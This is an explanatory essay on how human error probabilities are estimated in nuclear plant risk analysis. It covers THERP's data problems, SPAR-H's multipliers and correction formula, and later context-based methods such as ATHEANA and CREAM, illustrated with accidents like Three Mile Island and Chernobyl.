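But they do not give an error rate, because they count the errors and not the opportunities to make them. If plants report ten valves left closed in a year and workers handled such valves 1,000 times, the HEP is 0.01. If workers handled them 100,000 times, it is 0.0001. Rigby had already warned about this problem in factories, where a count of bad soldered joints per unit means little unless the analyst knows how many joints each unit has. He called data without good denominators "essentially useless" except as a guide to the kinds of failure that occur.

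A group at Iowa State University tried to avoid the problem by dividing the total number of operator errors at several plants by the elapsed time. This gives errors per hour, which is of little use in an event tree because the analyst needs a probability per occasion.

Voska and O'Brien tried to reconstruct the missing denominators, the number of opportunities for each error. Their method has three worksheets. On the first, the analyst classifies the error described in a report. On the second, the analyst uses plant drawings, procedures and technical specifications to work out how often staff do the same task in a year, and on how many similar pieces of equipment. On the third, the analyst adds up the errors and the opportunities across similar plants, allowing for shutdowns, and divides the errors by the opportunities.

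One of their examples comes from the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where operators had left an emergency cooling pump switched off and its suction valve closed. A licensed senior operator estimated 25 opportunities a year to make this error, which came to 1,732 across 22 plants and four and a half years. Brookhaven had found one such error in the reports, so the estimated HEP was 1/1,732, or about 0.0006. In the other, an operator at the Zion plant drained the wrong water tank. This was one error in 479 opportunities, or about 0.002.

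These figures come from real reactors, but each depends on a single event. If the opportunities were independent and equally risky, one error in 1,732 would give a 90% confidence interval for the true HEP of 0.00003 to 0.0027, with the upper bound about 90 times the lower. For a handbook entry with an error factor of 3, the upper bound is only nine times the lower, so in this case the judged value is presented as much more certain than the measured one.

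Few reports could be used even in this way. Earlier work at Brookhaven had found human errors in about 9% of some 11,800 reports. To calculate the number of opportunities for error without relying on opinion, Voska and O'Brien required that the error be clearly human, that staff repeat the task on a fixed schedule, and that a document show how often. Two reviewers independently applied these criteria to more than 500 errors and accepted between 13% and 25% of them, depending on the reviewer and the type of equipment. Voska and O'Brien estimated that about 2% of all reports were usable, or some 600 out of 30,000.

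The method also requires a fixed schedule, so it applies only to tasks such as testing and routine maintenance, and not to the crew's response to an accident.

The count of errors is unreliable too. A plant has to report only events that meet the regulator's criteria, and an operator who turns the wrong switch and immediately turns it back will rarely cause one, so the reports leave out most errors that somebody caught in time. An analyst who took an HEP from these reports and then applied THERP's recovery factors would count some of the recovery twice. Voska and O'Brien also found concern among HRA specialists that plants were not reporting all their errors, and thought the most obvious reason was fear of punishment by the NRC.

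Finally, the reports describe errors at the wrong level of detail for the handbook. Nearly all of them concern a component, such as a valve that someone failed to open. They seldom record that someone misread a meter or overlooked an alarm light, which are the kinds of error listed in THERP's tables. They also include little about PSFs such as stress, training or the quality of the procedure. Voska and O'Brien discussed this with Swain and Guttmann, who wrote the handbook, and concluded that HEPs from event reports would be too generic for its tables. They reported that an HEP could in some cases be anything from 0.0001 to 1, depending on the PSFs.

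Voska and O'Brien still judged their method practical and useful on the whole, partly because another data bank then under development had broader categories that could accept such figures. But of the 12 specialists who replied to their survey, all of whom would have used the data, five had moderate confidence in HEPs from the plants' own event reports, and seven had low or very low confidence. As a group, they ranked simulator experiments as the most accurate source, with expert judgment close behind and event reports third.

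The study also recommended ways to improve the records. The NRC could add a question to the report form about how many times a year staff do the task involved, since the plants were in the best position to know. It could let staff report errors anonymously to a neutral agency. It could also send knowledgeable observers into the plants to check HEPs directly. They would have to be inconspicuous, or the staff might make fewer errors than usual.

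### Provisional tables that stayed in use

Swain was disappointed with how this turned out. In 2008 he told Boring that the tables would have changed much more if anyone had done the research to produce hard data on human error probabilities. He had always said, he told Boring, that the tables were "not written in stone".

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had told experimenters what to measure. Boring quotes Julius Persensky, who had led human factors research at the NRC, as saying that HRA never clearly specified which values it needed or under what conditions. Human factors researchers, who study how to fit equipment to people, kept measuring things such as workload, which do not translate directly into an HEP. Analysts later built several databases, and the NRC searched the literature for human error data to support its newer methods, but THERP's tables were already in general use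 by then.

In the tables' defense, Swain and Guttmann stated the limitations explicitly. They issued the 1980 version as a draft "for interim use and comment" and called its data section an interim data bank. They also gave the human error probabilities uncertainty bounds, some a hundredfold wide, and recommended the values mainly for comparisons.

There was also no better source for the events that matter most in a PRA. Swain had argued in 1963 that if human factors specialists refused to supply numbers until they had good data, either engineers with no training in the subject would make up their own, or the human error rate in the reliability equations would stay at zero. An HEP of zero for a crew in an emergency is certainly wrong, and a rough estimate from someone who has studied human error is likely to be closer.

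This is a strong argument for including people in the model, but a much weaker one for any particular entry in the tables. The uncertainty bounds do not compensate for that weakness, because they also rest on judgment. If Swain and Guttmann misjudged how a reactor crew behaves in an emergency, both the value and its bounds could be wrong in the same direction.

The case for provisional numbers also depends on someone replacing them. Swain and Guttmann had good reason in 1983 to expect better data, but SPAR-H still drew on THERP's values in 2005.

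## SPAR-H: two base rates and eight multipliers

SPAR-H reduces the calculation of a human error probability (HEP) to a worksheet. The analyst starts from one of two nominal HEPs, rates eight conditions, and multiplies the nominal HEP by the multiplier for each rating. In THERP, the analyst divides the task into steps and looks up an error probability for each one.

### Why the NRC wanted a quicker method

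The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program takes events that have happened at plants, such as the discovery of a pump that would not have started, and uses a PRA to estimate how close each came to core damage. The estimates require HEPs for many crew actions at many plants.

THERP was too slow for that. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, write that a THERP analysis required considerable training and was difficult to complete under strict limits on time and resources. ASEP, the simplified THERP of 1987, was faster, but analysts used it mainly for rough screening estimates. In 1995 Harold Blackman and a colleague at the government's Idaho laboratory produced a simpler method for the precursor program. It was later named SPAR-H after the NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, with an H for human reliability.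 Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005), in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, published the version with the current worksheets.

The developers also wanted to avoid matching tasks to table entries. Boring and Blackman argue that such matching was inflexible and prone to error, because a new task may not resemble anything in the tables. Conditions such as time pressure and poor procedures can apply to any task.

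SPAR-H covers only the quantification stage. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the NRC's risk analysts, assumes that someone has already identified the HFE and represented it properly in the risk model.

### The worksheet

The analyst first decides whether the HFE involves diagnosis, action or both. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis means any mental work, from figuring out what has gone wrong to deciding to act. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because most HFEs in the NRC's models involve much more thought than pushing a switch. Leaving out diagnosis reduces the nominal HEP from 0.011 to 0.001.

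The analyst then rates eight PSFs. A nominal rating has a multiplier of 1, and the 2005 worksheets give these multipliers for the other ratings:

| PSF | Worse than nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate (HEP is 1), barely adequate (10) | Extra (0.1), expansive (0.01) |
| Stress | Extreme (5), high (2) | None |
| Complexity | High (5), moderate (2) | Obvious diagnosis (0.1, diagnosis only) |
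| Experience and training | Low (10 for diagnosis, 3 for action) | High (0.5) |
| Procedures | Not available (50), incomplete (20), poor (5) | Symptom-oriented (0.5, diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics of displays and controls | Missing or misleading (50), poor (10) | Good (0.5) |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit (HEP is 1), degraded (5) | None |
| Work processes | Poor (2 for diagnosis, 5 for action) | Good (0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action) |

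With symptom-oriented procedures, the crew can respond to the readings without first working out which part has broken. Work processes include communication, management and the plant's culture. A second set of worksheets covers reactors at low power or shut down. The only difference is that the analyst can choose a multiplier between 0.1 and 0.01 when there is expansive time for diagnosis.

Whaley and colleagues want analysts to rate a PSF as other than nominal only if they have enough information to judge it and it significantly influences the HFE in question. If the information is missing, the multiplier is 1. An analyst who knows nothing about the crew's training therefore gets the same HEP as one who has checked the training and found it ordinary. This default is convenient, but it makes the HEP too low when the unknown condition turns out to be bad.

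### A worked example and the correction

Suppose a crew has 45 minutes to diagnose a fault and respond to it. The response takes 20 minutes, including a small margin. Whaley and colleagues assign those 20 minutes to the action first, which leaves 25 for diagnosis. If the crew needs all 25, the diagnosis time is barely adequate (×10). Several unexpected alarms make stress high (×2), the fault is moderately complex (×2), and the procedure is poor (×5). The other four PSFs are nominal.

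The product of the multipliers, *C*, is 10 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 200. Multiplying the nominal HEP of 0.01 by 200 gives 2.0, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more PSFs are worse than nominal, the analyst therefore has to use a correction, in which *N* is the nominal HEP:

HEP = *N* × *C* / (*N* × (*C* − 1) + 1)

In the example this is 2 / 2.99, or 0.67, so the crew would fail to diagnose the fault in time about two times in three.

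The formula multiplies the odds of an error by *C*, instead of multiplying its probability. An HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 200 gives about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67. The result stays below 1 however large *C* is. When the HEP is small, the correction makes almost no difference. An action with high stress, moderate complexity and low training has a *C* of 12, and its HEP is 0.0119 instead of 0.012.

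Because the correction applies only from the third negative PSF on, adding a negative PSF can lower the HEP. A diagnosis with barely adequate time and low training has a *C* of 100 and an uncorrected HEP of 1. If the crew is also under high stress, *C* rises to 200, the correction applies, and the HEP falls to 0.67. Using the correction in every case would remove the anomaly, since the HEP would be 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it.

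The analyst then fills in the action part of the example. If stress is high and everything else is nominal, the HEP for the action is 0.002. The analyst adds this to the HEP for diagnosis, which leaves the total at about 0.67, and then adjusts for dependence with the same formulas as in THERP. Finally, the analyst applies a minimum value. Without one, a diagnosis with every credit for good conditions would have an HEP of one in a million.

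### Where the two base rates came from

The 2005 manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman reconstructed the multipliers' origin in 2007, twelve years after the first version of the method. They also traced the nominal human error probabilities, which had not changed since the first version.

The 0.01 for diagnosis is the median in THERP's Table 20-1 for a control room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an event. The 30 minutes comes from a general rule that operators should have that long before they must act. However, Table 20-1 is THERP's pessimistic screening curve, and its nominal curve gives 0.001 at 30 minutes. SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis is therefore ten times THERP's nominal value for the same case. A regulator may well prefer a cautious number, but an analyst who takes "nominal" at face value will not know that it is cautious.

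The multipliers of 10, 0.1 and 0.01 for available time are the same table's values at 20 minutes, an hour and a day, divided by its value at 30 minutes. But the table is in minutes, while SPAR-H mainly compares the time available with the time required. A crew that has five minutes for a five-minute task gets a multiplier of 10, and so does a crew that has three hours for a three-hour task. A curve of HEPs against minutes doesn't show that these two crews are equally likely to fail.

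SPAR-H's base error rate of 0.001 for action comes from the WASH-1400 estimate for operating a switch by mistake and from several THERP entries with the same value, such as the one for misreading a digital display. Swain and Guttmann produced both sets of figures.

### Where the multipliers came from

For most of the other multipliers, experts judged which THERP entry best represented each level of a PSF, and the developers divided that entry's HEP by the nominal HEP. Often they could find a match only for diagnosis or only for action, and in the 1995 version they then used the same multiplier for both.

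Some matches are close, such as the multipliers of 2 and 5 for stress, which are THERP's figures for skilled staff doing step-by-step tasks. For diagnosis under extremely high stress, however, the developers chose an HEP of 0.05, while THERP gives 0.25. Boring and Blackman defend the lower figure as a balance between giving operators credit and acknowledging the risk, given how little data there was on extreme stress.

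Other matches are less direct. THERP has no entry for complexity, so the developers used its HEPs for responding to several alarms at once. The HEP for three alarms, 0.001, became the nominal level. The HEP for four, 0.002, became "moderately complex", and the HEP for six, 0.005, became "highly complex". An analyst who rates a puzzling leak as moderately complex is therefore applying the ratio of THERP's estimate for four alarms to its estimate for three.

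Two of the original six PSFs had no clear source in THERP. For fitness for duty, the developers had little evidence about degrees of unfitness and chose a cautious multiplier of 25. For crew dynamics, they reasoned that a crew that communicates badly performs about as badly as one with poor training or no procedures, so they assigned the same multiplier, 10.

The developers changed several values when they revised the method in 1999 and 2005:

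| Condition | Multiplier in 1995 | Multiplier in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 10 | 50 |
| Poor ergonomics | 5 in an old plant | 10 |
| Low experience and poor training, for action | 10 | 3 |
| Poor crew dynamics (later, work processes) | 10 | 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action |
| Unfit for duty | 25 | None (HEP is 1) |

THERP's tables had not changed in the meantime. For missing procedures, the developers first cited an entry that implied only a doubling of errors, and later a different one with an HEP of 0.05. For fitness and work processes, they turned to HEART and CREAM. Boring and Blackman say other changes were expert judgments meant to reduce values that were too pessimistic and to strengthen effects that earlier versions had undercounted. The revisions may well be improvements, but a value is not a measurement if it can change fivefold without new error counts from control rooms.

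The 1999 revision also added new credits for good conditions, after discussions with the regulator. Boring and Blackman's claim that experts inferred these values, with no direct link to THERP or to empirical data, is too sweeping. Their own mapping links the credits for extra time and for an obvious diagnosis to THERP entries, and the credits for good training and good ergonomics go back to the 1995 version, which based them on THERP. The claim does hold for the 0.5 for symptom-oriented procedures, which the developers extrapolated from the multipliers for bad procedures. Boring and Blackman also describe the credits as conservative, with a negligible effect on the HEP. A factor of 0.5 is modest, but expansive time divides the HEP by 100, more than any other credit.

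### Counting one condition twice

The formula treats the eight PSFs as independent, although Gertman and colleagues acknowledged in the manual that nobody knew how such a large group of factors depended on one another. A shortage of time causes stress, for example, so an analyst who rates both may count one difficulty twice. Even when the factors don't overlap, it is unclear whether their effects multiply.

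Whaley and colleagues leave overlap between factors to the analyst's judgment. If a task takes a long time because it is complex, they tell the analyst to decide whether time or complexity is the main difficulty and penalize only that one. The analyst can count both only if each would be a problem on its own. They also warn that stress often results from limited time, high complexity, or poor procedures or training.

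In the worked example, three of the four negative ratings could overlap in this way. If the analyst decides that the stress and complexity are side effects of the lack of time, only the time and procedures multipliers apply, and the HEP is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the analyst decides instead, for the same crew and fault, that the fault's complexity makes time short and stress high, only the complexity and procedures multipliers apply, and the HEP is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

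Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, tried to correct for overlap mathematically, using correlations that Park, Jung and Kim had calculated from incident reports at Korean nuclear plants. Of the 28 pairs of PSFs, 27 were positively correlated. The correlation was 0.65 between available time and stress, 0.65 between training and procedures, and 0.59 between stress and complexity.

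Takao and colleagues assumed that the multiplier of 5 for high complexity already includes the effect of the stress that usually comes with it. They then calculated how much of the 5 is due to complexity alone. If *M* is the original multiplier and *r* the correlation, the reduced multiplier *x* satisfies

*x* × (1 + *r* × (*x* − 1)) = *M*.

The expression in parentheses is the expected multiplier for stress when the multiplier for complexity is *x*. With a correlation of 0.59, a multiplier of 5 falls to 2.6 and a multiplier of 2 to 1.5. Extreme stress and high complexity together would multiply the HEP for a diagnosis by 6.7 instead of 25. In the worked example, where both multipliers are 2, the HEP falls from 0.67 to 0.54.

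According to Boring and Blackman, the multipliers came from separate THERP tables, one for stress and one for the number of alarms. The calculation instead assumes that they came from a large body of data in which stress and complexity occurred together, so it may remove an effect of stress that the complexity multiplier never included. The correlations are also uncertain, because they come only from incidents that plants reported, and an investigator who notices one problem may be more likely to look for others. Still, they are good evidence that bad conditions tend to occur together, so analysts will often have to decide whether the multipliers overlap.

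### Multiplying or adding

Even without overlap, the formula assumes that each condition has the same proportional effect whatever the other conditions are. A poor procedure multiplies the HEP by five whether the crew is calm with hours to spare or frightened with only minutes.

The NRC asked the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how analysts should combine such effects, because the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adds most of them together. The NRC issued the resulting review, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, in 2024. For the review, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) searched the literature and interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods. Two of the interviews were about SPAR-H.

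The developers generally said there was no strong mathematical reason for multiplying. They multiplied because earlier methods had, starting with THERP. The summary of the SPAR-H interviews gives the same explanation and also claims that the data supported the choice and that a product was a good way to account for interactions among the PSFs. It concedes that critics were right to object to treating the PSFs as independent. The correction for high HEPs came from statisticians.

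The experiments that Baweja and colleagues found mostly support adding the effects. Researchers who exposed people to two stresses at once, such as heat and noise, rarely found a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate ones. The developer of HEART had found no consistent evidence of a greater effect either. A developer of NARA, a later version of HEART for nuclear plants, disagreed, saying that in some data several conditions together had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

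This evidence does not settle the matter for a control room. Most of the experiments tested only one or two conditions, but a SPAR-H analyst may combine four or five. Results also depend on what the researchers measured. For example, two stresses might each add a fixed number of seconds to a response and still multiply the probability that it comes too late. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that test three conditions at a time.

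The choice matters more as the number of bad conditions grows. Two multipliers of 2 give a factor of 4 if the analyst multiplies them and 3 if the analyst adds their separate increases. In the worked example, the four conditions acting separately would raise the HEP of 0.01 by 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.16. The possible results for the diagnosis are:

| Treatment of the four conditions | HEP |
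|---|---|
| Multiply, with no correction | 2.0 |
| Multiply, with SPAR-H's correction | 0.67 |
| Same, with the multipliers of Takao and colleagues for stress and complexity | 0.54 |
| Count only time and procedures | 0.5 |
| Add the separate increases | 0.16 |
| Count only complexity and procedures | 0.1 |

A plant manager could conclude from any of the possible values that the procedure needs work. Several of the methods' developers likewise regarded an HEP above 1 as a sign that the situation needed fixing, and many wanted to put less emphasis on the numbers. A PRA, however, uses the number to calculate the accident frequency. If the crew's failure leads directly to core damage, an HEP of 0.67 contributes about four times as much to the total as one of 0.16.

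### What the simple form buys

The most obvious benefit of SPAR-H is speed, because an analyst who knows the plant and the event can rate eight conditions without first working through every step of the procedure. Whaley and colleagues still expect the analyst to study the situation and estimate realistically how long the crew needs, so the worksheet saves more time on the calculation than on the investigation.

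It also makes the result easy to trace. A reviewer who doubts the 0.67 can see that the largest multiplier was for time, ask for the evidence that diagnosis takes 25 minutes, change the rating, and recalculate. With nominal time, *C* would be 20 and the HEP would fall to 0.17.

A common format also helps a regulator compare plants. NRC analysts rate the same eight conditions and use the same multipliers at every plant, so two HEPs differ because of the ratings, not the choice of method. If the nominal HEP for diagnosis is too high, it is too high for every plant, and comparisons are still useful. An error in one multiplier distorts comparisons more. If the multiplier of 50 for missing procedures is too high, a plant with that problem will look worse than it should beside a plant whose main problem is training.

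## Decisions, violations and other errors the early methods leave out

THERP and SPAR-H both estimate how often a crew will fail at an action it is supposed to perform. From about 1990, critics objected that serious accidents seldom come from this kind of failure. According to *New methods for human reliability analysis*, the unsafe acts in real accidents are "decidedly different" from those the analyses produce. Ed Dougherty, an American reliability analyst, called for a second generation of methods, and several groups tried to build one. The critics' objection combines several arguments, some much stronger than others.

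### Acting on a wrong picture of the plant

Unlike a pump, an operator acts on an understanding of what is happening in the plant, so one misunderstanding can lead to a series of wrong actions, each of which would be sensible if that understanding were correct.

This happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened to release pressure, as it should, but then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Meanwhile, the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, because steam forming elsewhere pushed water into it. The operators' training had stressed the danger of filling that tank completely. They concluded that the system held too much water, so within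 about five minutes they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and they also drained off more water. The leak went on for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

An analyst listing the steps for handling a leak would have included keeping the emergency pumps running, and could have assigned a small HEP to forgetting it. But these operators were following their training for an overfilled system, not forgetting a step. Multiplying separate HEPs for cutting back the pumps, draining water and leaving the valve open would have given a tiny probability, even though a single belief explains all three actions.

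THERP offers two ways to deal with this. One is to assign complete dependence to the actions, which requires the analyst to guess beforehand what the crew will wrongly believe. The other is to use the diagnosis curve in the 1983 handbook, on which the nominal HEP falls to 0.0001 after an hour. The crew at Three Mile Island had still not found the leak after two hours. One accident cannot refute a probability of one in 10,000, but it does expose the curve's assumption that more time will probably correct a failed diagnosis. A crew that has settled on the wrong explanation may instead spend the extra time fitting new evidence into it.

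Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, made a related complaint about such curves, which he considered "virtually impervious to context". For example, operators know that the water tank for emergency cooling will eventually run low, so the alarm doesn't surprise them. An analyst who starts the clock at the alarm ignores their preparation, while one who starts it at the beginning of the accident overstates it.

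*Human centered modeling in human reliability analysis* traces the problem to a limited version of the stimulus-organism-response scheme, in which a signal goes into a person and an action comes out. This version neglects the operators' active role and their culture, attitudes and goals. Dougherty thought the scheme itself was harmless and the difficulty was representing everything that goes on in the organism. He pointed out that HRA only has to explain a trained crew with written procedures and instruments, not everyday life.

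The industry responded to Three Mile Island by introducing symptom-oriented procedures, which weakened the argument somewhat. In *Human errors of commission revisited*, Dougherty describes an event that tested them, at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska in July 1992. A safety valve stuck open and the crew did not know it. The pressure gauge in front of them read too high, and two other gauges with different readings were out of sight on a back panel. The shift's technical adviser found the mismatch and reported it, but he came from a different team, and the supervisor believed the operator he normally worked with. The crew shut down two of the three emergency pumps.

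The error closely resembled the one in 1979 but had a negligible effect. The procedures did not require the crew to identify the leak, and the crew got new evidence of it 19 minutes after the reactor shut down, when escaping water burst a disk on a storage tank. A PRA therefore needs the probability that the crew misunderstands what is happening and that nothing corrects the mistake in time. Changes to the plant can lower the chance that a mistake goes uncorrected, even if crews are just as likely to make it.

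### Actions that no procedure lists

The difficulty of listing every wrong action extends to decisions to break a rule and to bad decisions by managers.

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 involved all of these. The staff wanted to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They switched off the emergency cooling system for the test. The grid controller then delayed the shutdown, so a night shift that had not prepared for the test had to run it. The reactor's power fell almost to zero, and the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again. They went ahead at about 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700. They also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the test began. When they pressed the emergency button, a design flaw caused the rods to increase the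 power at first as they went in. The designers had known about the flaw for about three years but had not corrected it or made sure the operators understood it.

International investigators at first mainly blamed the operators. In 1992 they gave much more weight to the design and the way the Soviet industry managed safety, and they found that some of the alleged violations had not broken any rule in force at the time. This matters for HRA because experts had trouble agreeing on which actions were errors, even with hindsight.

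The defense against the argument is that a PRA has to include only the wrong actions that defeat a safety function, not every possible one. There are few ways to disable an emergency pump, for example. Someone can switch it off, close a valve, or block the signal that starts it. Working backwards from the equipment makes the list manageable for hazards that engineers already understand. It would not have been enough at Chernobyl, where the analyst would also have had to know about the flaw in the control rods. The gap in the list there came as much from ignorance of the reactor as from the unpredictability of people.

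The British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts into slips (failures of attention), lapses (failures of memory), mistakes (carrying out a bad plan) and violations (knowingly breaking a rule). Dougherty adopted this classification with changes. He was content to use THERP for slips and lapses, and focused on the acts that people intend.

His main example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which lost the water supply to its steam generators in 1985. The procedure called for a drastic form of emergency cooling that, by his account, no plant had ever used. The operators held off because they expected their colleagues to restore the normal supply, and the colleagues did. The regulator kept the plant shut for 14 months for the violation. But the plant's owner rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done, because it had turned out to be safer. An analyst who treated every violation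 as a failure would have misclassified this one. To assign a probability to harmful violations, the analyst has to know how often crews depart from procedures and how often they are right to do so.

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), in *INTENT*, tried to supply the missing numbers. They accepted that THERP covers some errors of commission, such as choosing the wrong switch or misreading a display, but argued that it leaves out errors of intention, which lie "more in the thinking than in the doing". They looked for such errors in a nuclear data bank and found none. They then reviewed more than 250 event reports and used two techniques for finding possible errors to draw up a list of 20 sources. Seven human factors specialists estimated an HEP for each, first with every condition at its best and then with every condition at its worst. These are some of the results:

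| Source of error | HEP, best conditions | HEP, worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a procedure, with potentially catastrophic consequences | 0.00006 | 0.075 |
| Getting around a procedure, with minor consequences | 0.00033 | 0.086 |
| Tolerating an out-of-range situation, with minor consequences | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Violating a procedure and reconfiguring equipment | 0.00055 | 0.083 |
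| Noticing symptoms but misinterpreting them | 0.0042 | 0.1 |
| Poor safety culture causing several failures at once | 0.0046 | 0.2 |

For a particular case, the analyst rates 11 PSFs, weights them by importance, and uses the combined score to find an HEP between the two extremes. The extremes in the first row differ by a factor of 1,250, so the HEP depends largely on the ratings.

The specialists had no measurements to guide them. Gertman and colleagues considered a more structured way to elicit the estimates, but it required two similar tasks with known error rates for calibration, and they found none that were suitable. They also rejected a rule of thumb that an error of commission is a tenth as likely as an omission, and an error of intention a tenth as likely as one of commission. They thought it very improbable that so many kinds of error had one general rate, which is surely right.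 But their own entries are also broad. The fourth row gives a probability that somebody will reconfigure equipment against the rules, but it doesn't specify which equipment, and the effect on the plant depends on that.

Management decisions fit even less well, because each one can affect many branches of a PRA at once. The failure to explain the control rods to Chernobyl's operators affected every shift at every reactor of the same type. In SPAR-H, the analyst applies the multiplier for poor work processes to one HFE at a time. That raises each HEP but does not represent a common cause that makes several safeguards fail together.

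### Context against the base rate

After discussing Davis-Besse, Dougherty wrote that "context is everything". By context he meant the conditions of a particular event, such as the instrument readings and the time available. *Human error analysis*, by Moura, Beer and colleagues, reports that several later methods treat context as the fundamental element and give less weight to the task and to any inherent probability of error.

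Some invented numbers show why this could matter. Suppose that in 99 leaks out of 100 the instruments are correct, and the crew then wrongly stops the emergency pumps one time in 10,000. In the other leak a false reading suggests that the reactor has plenty of water, and the crew stops the pumps half the time. The overall HEP is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051.

About 98% of the errors come from the 1% of leaks with a false reading. An analyst who studied only ordinary leaks would underestimate the HEP by a factor of about 50, no matter how many crews took part.

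A base rate also has to be defined for a particular unit of work, but Dougherty objected that THERP has no rule for when to stop splitting a task into smaller parts. Bell and Swain's ten valves are an example of this problem.

The early methods can already represent a bad context. An analyst who thought of the false reading could apply SPAR-H's multiplier of 50 for misleading displays to the diagnosis and get 0.5, the same value as in the example. But the analyst has to think of it first, and nothing in the worksheet prompts a search for a gauge that fails but still shows a plausible reading. The argument is therefore much stronger as a criticism of how analysts search for trouble than as a criticism of base rates.

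The emphasis on context did not solve the shortage of data either. Dougherty acknowledged in 1993 that the contextual approach could not yet produce a probability. He expected that the lack of data might make it indistinguishable at that stage from methods that simply rate a set of influences.

### What Swain's handbook already covered

THERP was less crude than critics can make it look. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has tables for errors of commission, a diagnosis curve and a long chapter on performance shaping factors (PSFs), which include the workplace, the instructions, the complexity of the task, the person's own characteristics, and physical and mental stresses. Dougherty credited Swain with having written more than most about these factors. He also thought Swain was fundamentally right to begin with the procedures, since in a nuclear plant an error or a violation can only be judged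 against them. He thought the controversies over THERP concerned its details.

Swain and Guttmann also acknowledged the "absence of models that estimate the reliability of cognitive processes in applied situations" (quoted by Gertman and colleagues). Their diagnosis curve was a stopgap for abnormal events, and it gives no human error probability for a bad decision during maintenance or normal operation.

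This is a good answer to the claim that the early analysts never thought about cognition or context, but a weaker one to criticism of their results. A PRA uses the numbers, and the calculation includes far less than the chapters discuss. An analyst could read the handbook's whole discussion of misleading displays and still have only a small adjustment to make to a table entry for misreading a dial.

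### ATHEANA's search for misleading situations

ATHEANA, which Brookhaven National Laboratory and others developed for the NRC in the 1990s, centers on the search for error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and PSFs that make an error likely. The analyst chooses an HFE, such as stopping the emergency pumps too early, and describes how the accident would normally unfold. The analyst then looks for variations that could make the wrong action seem right, such as a leak that develops unusually slowly or a gauge that sticks.

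The HEP is the sum, over all the contexts found, of

P(context) × P(unsafe act in that context) × P(no correction in time).

Equipment data can often provide part of the first term. The other two usually come from expert elicitation. A facilitator leads people such as operators, trainers and risk analysts in a discussion of the scenario, and they estimate the probabilities. In the earlier example, the false reading and the wrong response have a joint probability of 0.005. If the experts think the crew will fail to restart the pumps one time in ten, this context contributes 0.0005 to the HEP.

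Dougherty examined an example of this kind from ATHEANA's own documentation, in which the pressure and water level readings both fail, so the crew turns off the emergency pumps during a small leak. He found much to like in the method but thought the experts had overlooked what would happen next. Signs of the leak would appear outside the cooling system within minutes, several steps in the procedures would lead the crew to restart the pumps, and the core would take hours to melt. If he was right and the crew would fail to recover only one time in 100, the contribution would fall to 0.00005. An estimate that carefully accounts for context can therefore still be too high if the analysis stops at the moment of the error.

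He also disliked the term "error-forcing", because if a situation really forces an action, the crew had no chance of success and it makes little sense to call the action an error. He objected to the focus on errors of commission too, because at Fort Calhoun the crew both reduced the emergency flow and failed to increase it, for the same reason.

ATHEANA still relies on analysts to imagine the contexts and on experts to judge what a crew would do in each. The more unusual the context, the less likely it is that anyone has seen a crew in it. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's safety regulator, Bell and Holroyd (2009) judged ATHEANA resource-intensive and in need of further development.

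### CREAM's control modes

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, published CREAM in 1998. Its basic version has no base rate for the task at all. The analyst rates nine conditions, including the time available, the number of goals the crew must pursue at once, and how well the crew works together. The analyst then counts how many of them improve performance and how many reduce it. The two counts determine a control mode, which describes how far ahead people are thinking, and each mode has a range of error probabilities:

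| Control mode | How people choose their next action | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | They plan ahead with wider goals in mind | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | They follow a known procedure or rule | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | They react to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | They act almost at random | 0.1 to 1 |

Some evidence supports the modes themselves. In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton et al. had teams manage a simulated energy network. The researchers could reliably sort the teams' behavior into the four modes, and the teams moved through the modes in the order Hollnagel had predicted. These results support the description of how control breaks down, but not the probabilities in the last column.

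The ranges are wide and overlap. An HEP of 0.005 could fall in the strategic or tactical range, and one of 0.05 could fall in the tactical or opportunistic range. In the small event tree for the backup pump, the tactical range would put the frequency of core damage between 0.000006 and 0.0001 a year. An analyst who needs a single figure can use CREAM's extended version, which assigns a nominal probability to each kind of cognitive failure, such as a faulty diagnosis, and adjusts it for the conditions. This version uses a base rate again, but applies it to a mental function instead of a physical step.

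### MERMOS and the crew as part of a system

MERMOS, from the French electricity company EDF, takes as its unit of analysis the whole system of crew, procedures and control room equipment, rather than the individual error. The system has a mission, such as restoring cooling within half an hour, and the analyst looks for coherent ways it could fail that mission. For instance, a crew might follow the procedure correctly but wait too long for a reading to settle. A list of individual errors would leave out this failure because no one made a slip.

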